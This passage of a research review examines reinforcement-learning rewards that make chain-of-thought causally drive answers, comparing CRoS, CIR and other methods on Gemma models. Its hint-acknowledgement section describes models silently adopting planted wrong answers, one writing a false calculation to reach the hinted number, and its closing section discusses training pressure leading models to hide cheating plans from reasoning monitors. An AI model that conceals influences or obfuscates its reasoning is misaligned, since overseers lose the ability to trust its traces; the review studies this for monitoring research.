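| Correct, E | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.90 | +0.77 | +0.15 |
| Three wrong | not ranked | 0 | 0.20 | −1.29 | −1.22 |

Even the lowest-ranked correct response scores well above the wrong ones, so a response gains nothing here by ending with an arbitrary answer like 557. Response E, whose answer became slightly more probable when its lines were scrambled, gets almost no reinforcement.

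Ranking discards the size of the differences between scores. If the five scores had been 0.001 to 0.005, the rewards would have been the same, and GRPO would have learned from what is probably noise. The weight of 0.3 also matters less than it seems. When all eight responses are correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only because of the ranking, so if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the top response scores +1.53 whatever the weight.

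Without ranking, CRoS did worse than no causality reward. Averaged over five difficulty settings on unfamiliar puzzles, accuracy was 38.0% with the outcome reward alone, 34.5% with the raw CRoS score, and 39.8% with the ranked score at the same weight of 1.0. Lowering the ranked score's weight to 0.3 raised accuracy to 41.3%. Much of the method's success therefore depends on ranking the scores and on the choice of weight.

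### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar puzzles

The main experiments trained Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym. In AIW, the model answers questions about siblings, friends or colleagues, such as how many female colleagues Matilda has. In Survo, it fills in the missing numbers of a grid so that the rows and columns add up. Yu and colleagues chose these puzzles because the base model did badly on them and each question has one right answer. Training lasted 300 steps of 32 questions, with eight responses per question, so it covered at most 9,600 of the 12,000 training problems.

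They measured out-of-domain accuracy on five other ReasoningGym tasks where writing out reasoning helps. In two, the model combines numbers to reach a target. The others are knights-and-knaves puzzles (where some speakers always lie), puzzles about who owns what, and logic circuits. The first test had 100 questions per task, and an appendix repeats it with 500. The table gives accuracy in percent at the default difficulty. SR is the sufficiency reward from the CIR paper, which measures whether another model can recover the answer from the trace.

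| Reward | In-domain | Out-of-domain, 500 questions | Out-of-domain, 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.0 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Outcome only | 34.5 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| Outcome + early answering | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.3 |
| Outcome + CIR | 32.5 | 34.2 | 35.4 |
| Outcome + adding mistakes | 34.5 | 43.0 | 41.9 |
| Outcome + SR | 31.0 | 43.8 | 40.6 |
| Outcome + CRoS | 34.5 | 46.8 | 44.9 |

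On the puzzles from training, the rewards lead to nearly the same scores. On unfamiliar puzzles, both truncation rewards led to scores 7 to 9 points lower than the outcome reward in each test, and no better than the untrained model's.

CRoS's main result is a 5-point lead over the outcome reward in the smaller test. With 500 questions, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, and it shrank to 1.3 points in the larger test. Yu and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question in the smaller test. The average accuracy of a single answer was 45.8% for CRoS and 44.2% for the outcome reward, a gap close to the one in the larger test. SR and adding mistakes also led the outcome reward in the smaller test but fell behind it in the larger one, which left CRoS as the only causality reward ahead of it.

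Averaged over all five difficulty settings, the larger test gives 40.2% for CRoS and 38.5% for the outcome reward. With 12,500 questions per model, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. It could still be due to chance in training, because the tables give one figure per method with no range over repeated runs. The larger test also did not support the claim that CRoS helps more on harder problems. CRoS led by 3.0 points on easy problems and 4.1 on hard ones, but trailed by 1.2 on medium-hard ones.

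### A larger model and other training puzzles

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with three of the rewards. Averaged over the five difficulty settings, CRoS reached 53.6%, the outcome reward 50.6% and adding mistakes 48.9%. CRoS beat the outcome reward on four settings and trailed it by 1.4 points on the hardest. Sampling many answers to each question gave CRoS a much larger lead over the outcome reward at the default difficulty, 58.9% against 50.7%. The two ways of measuring also disagreed for the 4B model, but in the opposite direction.

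They also trained the 4B model on other puzzles, either Survo alone or five kinds of game. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy at the default difficulty, in percent.

| Reward | AIW and Survo | Survo alone | Five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 41.8 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Early answering | 34.2 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| CIR | 34.2 | 43.4 | 39.2 |
| Adding mistakes | 43.0 | 33.8 | 38.4 |
| CRoS | 46.8 | 45.0 | 41.0 |

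The strongest evidence for CRoS is that it comes first in every column, although its lead in the last is only 0.2 points. The order of the other rewards changes with the training puzzles. CIR scored 7.6 points below the outcome reward after training on both puzzles, but 4.2 points above it after training on Survo alone. The adding-mistakes reward showed the opposite pattern. A ranking from one training set is therefore weak evidence of how these rewards would compare on another.

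### Trace quality

A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also had another language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, judge the traces. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the share of questions for which at least one of $K$ sampled responses has both a correct answer and a trace that the judge accepts. Averaged over values of $K$ up to 128, CRoS reached 43.4%, the outcome reward 41.4% and the base model 39.2%.

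Most of this gain comes from answering more questions correctly. At $K = 1$, 45.8% of CRoS responses had correct answers and the judge accepted 19.4% of all responses, so about 42% of the correct answers had an acceptable trace. The share was also about 42% with the outcome reward (18.8% out of 44.2%), and 48% with early answering, the reward that produced some of the shortest traces. For the 12B model, the share did improve, from 46% with the outcome reward to 51% with CRoS and 54% with adding mistakes.

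### How the earlier rewards changed the reasoning

The base model's traces averaged 1,331 tokens. Early answering cut the average to 350, close to CIR's 316, while the outcome reward alone raised it to 1,890 and CRoS raised it to 1,762.

The short traces were also less informative. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated 41% of the steps as informative with early answering and 31% with CIR, against 52% with the outcome reward and 54% with CRoS. Only 27% and 30% of the traces from the two truncation rewards explicitly derived their answer, compared with 74% for CRoS. Yu and colleagues had predicted this loophole. If a trace never derives the answer, the model chooses one only when it is forced to write it, and the answers forced at different points in the trace are likely to differ.

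With the adding-mistakes reward, the average trace was 754 tokens, and the share of traces with self-correction fell by a third. On the Countdown puzzles, where the model has to try out combinations of numbers, 31% of its steps contained a calculation, compared with 80% for the outcome reward and 74% for CRoS. Having fewer self-corrections and fewer calculations makes an inserted error more likely to go uncorrected, though the measure of self-correction is crude, since it counts words such as "wait" and "actually". The loss of these habits did not clearly reduce accuracy, which was slightly higher than with the outcome reward in the main test and slightly lower in the larger one.

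These results conflict with those of Yu and colleagues at Stanford, whose CIR reward made traces more concrete. The outcome reward's effect on each model may explain the difference. It often left the Stanford models with almost empty traces, so a CIR reward could only add text. Gemma's traces instead grew, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens compared with 1,024 for the Stanford models, so there was much more text to cut. In both studies, CIR reduced accuracy on familiar tasks only slightly. The Stanford models were tested on the tasks they had trained on, so their results could not have shown a loss on unfamiliar ones.

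To see whether short traces explained the lower accuracy, the North Carolina team combined the other rewards with SR, which should discourage empty traces. With CIR, traces lengthened from 316 to 1,376 tokens and out-of-domain accuracy rose from 34.2% to 38.2%. With early answering, length rose from 350 to 805 tokens and accuracy from 34.2% to 36.6%. With adding mistakes, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 39.6% even though traces doubled in length. Longer traces therefore recovered part of the accuracy lost with the truncation rewards, but all three combinations remained less accurate than the outcome reward alone.

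### Fairness to the other rewards

The CRoS team implemented all of these rewards itself, and some of its choices may have put the rewards it compared with CRoS at a disadvantage. For SR, the Stanford team recommended a very strong verifier and used GPT-4o-mini, whereas the CRoS paper uses a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B, the small model it is training. That frozen copy also writes the errors for adding mistakes. The CRoS team used the raw score for CIR with a weight of 1.0, which the Stanford team had found best for Qwen, but used ranked scores and a weight of 0.3 for CRoS.

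When Yu and colleagues gave CIR the same ranking and weight as CRoS, its accuracy in the 500-question test rose from 34.2% to 39.4%. This closed about two-fifths of its 12.6-point gap to CRoS, but CIR still scored below the outcome reward. Giving the adding-mistakes reward the smaller weight lowered its accuracy to 40.2%. Yu and colleagues made one change in the other rewards' favor by granting every causality reward only for correct answers, which removes the original CIR formula's incentive for unpredictable wrong endings.

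The comparison leaves out the indirect effect and filler tokens. Both replace the whole trace with text that does not depend on it, so the perturbed answer is the same kind of guess for every response to a question. Differences in reward would then mostly reflect the answers rather than the reasoning. Yu and colleagues also left out unlearning, because the model would have to forget steps from every sampled response. The comparison does not include LIFT, CSR and FaithMATE, which train without GRPO.

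### Acknowledging hints

CRoS's largest reported gain is in hint acknowledgement. Yu and colleagues took questions from 27 ReasoningGym tasks, kept those a model answered correctly, and added a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hint might be an opinion from the user, an answer in the question's metadata, a line from a grading program, or a message saying the model has gained unauthorized access to the answer. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash to count how often the trace acknowledged the hint when the model switched to the hinted answer.

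One question asks for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, which is 0.234375, but the metadata gives 0.24609375. The model trained with adding mistakes wrote $15 \times 0.25 \times 0.0625 = 0.24609375$, a false calculation that reaches the hinted number. The model trained with CRoS calculated 0.234375, wrote that the metadata suggested another answer, and adopted that answer. A reader could learn why the final answer is wrong only from the second trace.

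The table combines these results with the paper's sycophancy score, averaged over the same four types of hint. Sycophancy means adapting an answer to please or agree with someone. The score is presumably the share of questions on which the model adopts the hinted answer. The last column multiplies that share by the share of unacknowledged cases, which gives only a rough estimate because it uses averages over hint types and tasks. All figures are percentages.

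| Reward | Hint followed | Acknowledged, of those followed | Acknowledged, strict count | Hint followed silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.6 | 20.2 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| Outcome only | 13.9 | 18.8 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| Early answering | 15.4 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| CIR | 19.1 | 10.7 | 7.2 | 17.1 |
| Adding mistakes | 15.9 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| SR | 10.6 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| CRoS | 21.8 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 14.4 |

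CRoS had the highest acknowledgement rate for all four types of hint, from 13.0% for a user's opinion to 65.0% for unauthorized access. The judge sometimes accepted vague phrases such as "the provided information", so the researchers also did a strict count that included only traces naming the source of the hint or the answer it gave. CRoS still had the highest rate by a wide margin, at 26.0%.

However, the CRoS model also followed hints about twice as often as the base model. If the estimate in the last column is roughly right, it followed a hint without saying so on about 14% of questions, compared with 8.5% for the base model and 11% for the outcome reward. Someone who relies on traces to catch such influences would then miss more cases than before training, even though the model mentions a larger share of the hints it follows. The truncation rewards look worse, since they made models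 follow hints more often and mention them less.

### Fewer refusals

The team also used three benchmarks to test whether the models declined to answer questions that have no known or valid answer. CRoS had the lowest refusal rate on two of them, at 64.9% on AbstentionBench (70.2% for the base model) and 4.0% on the Impossible Test (11.3% for the base model). On Self-Aware, CRoS lowered the rate from 51.3% to 47.1%, and only CIR was lower, at 46.1%. Training with the outcome reward lowered the three rates less, to 68.7%, 7.6% and 50.7%.

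Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies on its trace may produce an answer there when it should refuse, then give that answer in its response. They think this may be an unavoidable result of rewarding causal dependence accurately. The same explanation would apply to the hints, since a suggested answer that enters the trace has more influence on a model that follows its trace. But SR left sycophancy at the base model's level, so not every reward for informative reasoning increases it.

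### Does order measure reasoning?

CRoS assumes that the lines of a trace contain the same information in any order. This is nearly true in the baker's problem, because each line states its own calculation. In a trace that transforms a matrix step by step, the meaning of "now reverse each row" depends on what came before, so shuffling changes the content as well as the order. Numbering the steps of a trace will probably lower its score, because the reader can use the numbers to restore the order, even though numbered steps are easier for a person to check.

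A more basic problem is the position of the answer. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied small models answering GSM8K problems from pre-written traces. Shuffling the steps lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Keeping the step that stated the answer at the end and shuffling the rest recovered 99% and 93% of the lost accuracy, respectively. The models mostly copied the last number that the trace presented as an answer. When Liu added a wrong number there, they copied it 87% to 95% of the time.

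CRoS moves the last line along with the rest. With four steps, only 1 of the 15 accepted orders leaves it in place. This matters if a model just copies the last number it reads. After the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the trace ends with "45 rolls remain", so the model answers 45, the probability of 18 drops sharply, and the trace gets a high score. After the order 3, 2, 1, 4, the trace still ends with 18 dollars, and the score is close to zero. Neither score depends on whether the model followed the calculation. For such a model, CRoS would favor traces that state the answer once, in the last line, and have other numbers earlier.

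It is unclear how far this applies to Gemma-3-4B. In Liu's tests, Gemma-2-2B was much better at rejecting a wrong number at the end, copying it only 12% to 19% of the time, but this result comes from a reduced set of problems because the test format did not suit the model. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were also more selective. On two logic tasks with lettered answers, 7% to 46% of the trace's benefit survived shuffling, compared with 68% or more on GSM8K arithmetic problems. Since CRoS trains partly on logic puzzles, step order may matter more to its scores than Liu's arithmetic results suggest. Shuffling every line except the last, as Liu did, would show how much of the CRoS score comes from the position of the answer.

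In much larger models, step order may hardly matter. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) took traces written by three openly available models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters, shuffled the lines, and asked each model for an immediate answer. The table gives accuracy in percent with the lines in their original order and shuffled.

| Benchmark | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1-671B |
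|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.0 → 78.0 | 91.3 → 90.9 | 88.7 → 89.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 58.1 → 55.6 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 78.8 → 78.8 |
| CodeElo (programming) | 55.9 → 46.3 | 50.3 → 43.4 | 63.5 → 61.0 |

In the paper's results, shuffling lowers accuracy by 2.5 to 9.6 points on programming and by 2.5 points for one model on science, which contradicts its claim that the loss is under half a point in every domain. The claim holds on mathematics, partly because long traces tend to repeat their answer. One trace in the paper contains its result, 70, more than six times, so any shuffle leaves a copy near the end. Repetition explains only part of this, because when Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B still solved 73.3% of the mathematics problems with the lines in order and 71.3% with them shuffled.

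Accuracy is a coarser measure than log-probability, so CRoS might still detect small differences in such models. But if shuffling barely changes the probability of the answer, a group of responses will have similar scores, and ranking will still spread them over the full range from −0.3 to +0.3. The 12B results show no sign of this problem yet. It is most likely to appear in large models trained on mathematics. CRoS will most likely keep working for programming, where the order of the lines still affects the answer.

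## What a changed answer shows about the reasoning

The training methods described so far treat a changed answer as a sign that the model used its reasoning, and an unchanged answer as a sign that it did not. Both inferences can fail. A model may use a step and still keep its answer when someone alters that step, and an answer may depend on text that gives a false account of where the answer came from.

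### Redundant steps

Sometimes an answer needs both a step and the text before it, so altering either one changes the answer. At other times, either one is enough to produce the answer. The usual example is a step that checks an earlier calculation, because the model can answer from the calculation or from the check. Altering only the check then leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that alters one step at a time shows no effect from the check.

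In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of redundancy in the three-digit addition traces of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI. For 111 + 435, the trace contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541", so 511 appears twice. When the researchers altered only the first copy, the next sum changed to match in 9.4% of cases. Altering only the second changed it in 21.1% of cases, and altering both changed it every time. Testing either copy alone would therefore suggest that the number has little effect on the next sum, even though changing both copies always changes the sum.

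Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a true-thinking score that gives a step credit in both situations. In a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues call them the "and" and "or" cases. Let $s$ be a step, $C$ the steps before it and $y^*$ the model's answer after the full trace. The researchers add small random offsets to the numbers in the step, which gives $s'$, or in all the steps before it, which gives $C'$. They then force an immediate answer. The score averages the size of two effects:

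$$N = p(y^* \mid q, C, s) - p(y^* \mid q, C, s'), \qquad S = p(y^* \mid q, C', s) - p(y^* \mid q, C', s'),$$

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|N| + |S|\big).$$

$N$ measures whether the answer needs the step when the earlier steps are intact. $S$ measures whether the step can lead to the answer when the earlier steps are wrong. The table applies the score to three steps from the baker's problem, using invented probabilities for the answer 18.

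| Step | Nothing altered | Step altered | Earlier steps altered | Both altered | $N$ | $S$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A roll costs 2 dollars", after the line that a bag holds 9 rolls | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| "Check: 45 rolls sell for 90 dollars, and 90 ÷ 5 = 18", used by the model | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| The same check, ignored by the model | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

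A test that alters only one step measures $N$, which is almost the same for the check the model uses and the check it ignores. Zhao and colleagues criticize Yu, Wang and colleagues' pruning method, which also leaves the earlier steps unchanged, for this reason.

The score is biased toward steps that decide the answer whatever comes before them. Only these steps can score close to 1, while a purely "and" step or a purely "or" step can't score above 0.5. A last line that states the result, which the model then copies, would be one of these steps. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

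On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME problems, steps by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. According to Zhao and colleagues, 12% of this model's self-checking steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those by a small Nemotron model.

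A low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the step, because the question stays the same and the model can often recalculate the answer from it. The altered text may also be obvious nonsense. In one printed example, the altered version of a trigonometry check contains "4/(cos x sin x)" and turns a square into a fourth power, and the probability of the answer barely changes. The model may have ignored the check or rejected the altered line as garbled.

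Experiments on the models' activations support the score to some extent. The researchers averaged the difference between the activations of high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, and added the resulting direction to the activations of an altered step that the model had been ignoring. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, this made 55.0% of the Qwen model's correct answers wrong, compared with 4.0% for a random direction. For a Llama model the figures were 17.6% and 3.5%. In two tests of this kind on MATH, directions based on the full score changed 38.0% and 62.5% of answers, compared with 10.0% and 41.6% for directions based on $N$ alone, so the "or" half of the score seems to pick out steps that $N$ misses.

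Zhao and colleagues also removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from 300 traces and fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on what remained. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and the average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one-third, although the paper reports 66%. They suggest that future work could use the score as a reinforcement learning reward. Unlike CIR or FRIT, this would reward a useful check. It might also reward restating the answer after every step, since each restatement could lead to the answer on its own when the earlier numbers are wrong.

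### Position in the trace

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that steps stop mattering after a certain point. They altered one step, cut everything after it and measured the effect as the percentage drop in the margin between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. They tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, PrOntoQA and a bracket-closing task, and report that the effect peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the trace and that later steps had little or even a negative effect.

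Their detailed results are less uniform. The effect peaked at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K and at step 9 or 11 of 12 on the bracket task. On PrOntoQA, two of the three models peaked at the last of 16 steps, so there was no decline to observe. They define the turning point as the step with the largest average effect, so later steps have smaller effects by definition. They also acknowledge that, because they cut the trace after the altered step, a small effect may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough.

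Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, let the model continue after the altered step and found that the alteration had steadily less effect the later it came in the trace. It led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at the middle and 22.5% at three-quarters. The difference in test procedure probably explains much of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. A model that has to answer immediately relies heavily on the latest line, which may contain the result, while a model that can keep writing has more correct earlier steps to use when the error comes late.

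### Difficulty

Jia and Mu's main finding is that models rely more on their reasoning traces when tasks are harder. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They then altered one step and had the model continue. Each cell in the table gives the model's accuracy on all questions, then the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, both in percent. MMLU tests knowledge of school and university subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

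| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5 / 3.9 | 74.8 / 22.3 | 57.9 / 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 / 12.4 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 40.1 / 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 38.5 / 5.1 | 52.4 / 2.7 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

The pattern is clear for Gemma and Llama but weaker for the DeepSeek model, whose reasoning training seems to make it better at recovering from errors. The researchers altered numbers on GSM8K and claims on the other benchmarks, so they also tested the missing combinations on Gemma. False claims on GSM8K led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time.

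Jia and Mu attribute this to how hard a task is for a particular model. However, Llama was about as accurate on GSM8K (55.3%) as Gemma was on BIG-Bench Hard (57.9%), and it followed the altered step less than a third as often. Something about the tasks besides their difficulty must matter. On MMLU, Gemma followed altered steps most often on the global facts subject (53.7%), which mostly tests recall. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept a confident false statement, which is different from relying on its own reasoning.

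Human annotators also found that some answers marked wrong on BIG-Bench Hard had been scored incorrectly. In a random sample, they put Gemma's rate on that benchmark at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. This was still higher than its rate on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. Zhao and colleagues doubt that harder problems guarantee faithful reasoning, because models wrote many low-scoring steps even on AIME problems. Both can be true, since a model may need its reasoning as a whole even if many of the steps are unnecessary.

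### The same reward on easy and hard questions

A reward for causal dependence usually applies equally to every question, but GRPO's normalization gives it the most influence on easy ones. Suppose all eight responses to an easy question are correct, four with a CIR of 0.01 and four with 0.03. Normalization turns their total rewards of 1.01 and 1.03 into −1 and +1, so a difference of only 0.02 in CIR becomes a gap of 2.

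Now suppose only four responses to a hard question are correct, and half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones have a CIR of 0.2, while the rest have 0.4. The correct responses score +0.78 and +1.18, respectively. The difference in CIR is ten times as large, but the gap in scores is only 0.4 because most of the variation comes from whether the answers are correct.

On an easy question, the model can find the answer without the trace, so the reward can only make the trace look necessary, for example by teaching the model to delay its answer. One remedy would be to apply the reward only to questions that the model gets wrong when it answers directly. The CRoS team did something similar for whole tasks by training on puzzles that the base model rarely solved.

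### Edits that change how the model reads its trace

An edited trace is text the model would not have written, and the model may process it differently from its own text. Kang and colleagues tested this on 256 addition problems with traces in a standard format. They altered one number and recorded whether the next number changed to match. It did 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

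When the model could continue writing after the error, it usually corrected the mistake. Of 60 continuations that the researchers labeled by hand, 73.3% openly corrected the error, 3.3% followed it to a wrong answer, 10.0% added an unnecessary step that brought the calculation back to the right answer, and 13.3% carried on from the error but still stated the right answer. The last two groups suggest that the model already had the answer and fitted its reasoning to it.

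To find out whether the edit itself caused this behavior, the researchers controlled the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on for each new one. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other problems without edits and forced the model to use them while it read an edited trace. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free. Patterns recorded from edited problems gave 14.7%, so forcing a pattern doesn't by itself produce the increase. The model apparently detects the edit and draws on other text instead, so the ordinary test understates how much it uses the step in unedited traces.

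The experiment covers one very simple task, and the effect was weaker for most other steps. Forcing the attention pattern is also an intervention, because it stops the model from attending elsewhere for the answer. When both copies of 511 were changed, the model always followed them, even though the line "111 + 400 = 611" is false. It therefore seems to be affected more by conflicting values within the trace than by false arithmetic or unnatural text. If so, an edit that changes every copy of a number would be a fairer test than one like CSR's operator swap, which leaves the old result in place.

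Training can teach a model to treat edited traces differently without changing how it uses its own. This risk is greatest for LIFT because it trains on disrupted traces. CRoS avoids part of the problem by using a frozen model to process the scrambled text.

Researchers can also test for dependence without inserting false text. *Thought Branches* resampled a model's own sentences. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a model at one stage of training received unedited traces that it had written at another stage. On 100 addition problems, the supplied reasoning clearly affected the answer, especially once the trace was complete. This shows that natural reasoning can influence answers, but not which steps are responsible.

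### Dependence and faithfulness

*SIFT* (2026) defines a trace as faithful if the computation it describes produces the answer. By this definition, a trace can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on its text. For example, a person can add two numbers mentally and then write down exactly how they did it. Erasing the note wouldn't change the answer, but the note is accurate. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test can't rule this out for a model, since it measures only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

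A reasoning step can also be unfaithful even when the answer depends on it. In one of the CRoS examples, a model wrote a false multiplication whose result matched a planted hint. The answer could depend entirely on that line without the line showing where the number came from.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* sets a higher standard, with three conditions. Sufficiency requires the trace to determine the answer. Completeness requires the prompt to add almost no information about the answer once the trace is known. Necessity requires the answer to change when someone perturbs the trace, so a changed answer is evidence only of this third condition. The false multiplication could still meet all three, because it contains the hinted number, leaves nothing for the prompt to add and controls the answer. The conditions test whether information passes through the trace, but they don't test whether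 the trace correctly reports where that information came from.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders to look for hidden influences inside five models. These autoencoders separate a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers identified the concepts that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after a trace. Removing these lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing randomly chosen features did. In a case study, some of the influential concepts never appeared in the written reasoning. However, the researchers used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a trace, where it probably needed the trace least.

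Defenders of dependence can reply that a trace can be useful to a reader without being a full account of the computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes a view, from Levy and colleagues, that a trace is an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. If the model uses the text as working memory, a reader can find an error there and change the answer by correcting it. Jia and Mu point out that if it doesn't, errors in the trace cause false alarms and a clean trace may hide a shortcut. Correcting answers through the trace therefore requires dependence, though dependence doesn't guarantee that the trace mentions everything important.

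Jia and Mu note that their altered steps resemble text that reaches a model from outside, such as tool output, a retrieved document or another model's reasoning. A model that follows its trace more closely will probably also follow such text more closely when it is false or malicious. The CRoS model's greater tendency to adopt hints fits this concern.

### Training pressure on the reasoning

Many researchers who want to monitor models by reading their reasoning are wary of any reward that depends on it. If training penalizes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may cheat without writing down the plan. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the reasoning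 during reinforcement learning.

The usual reply is that rewards like CIR and CRoS score the reasoning's effect on the answer, not its content. Neither reward penalizes a model for writing that it intends to cheat. If that sentence contributes to the answer, deleting it could lower the score.

This reply is only partly convincing, because a reward can change the content of a trace without evaluating it. The truncation rewards led Gemma to stop writing out derivations, and the adding-mistakes reward made self-correction rarer. These effects were unintended, but they leave a monitor with less to read. The sufficiency reward and CSR's verifier also do judge content. Even CIR has to process the trace to calculate a reward, so it puts direct pressure on the reasoning, unlike an outcome reward.

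Hiding the trace from graders doesn't protect it either, since outcome rewards alone left some of the Stanford models with nearly empty traces. A developer therefore has to compare the two kinds of pressure with a test that neither one optimizes. Hint acknowledgement can serve as that test for a model trained on truncation, as long as the developer never uses it as a reward.
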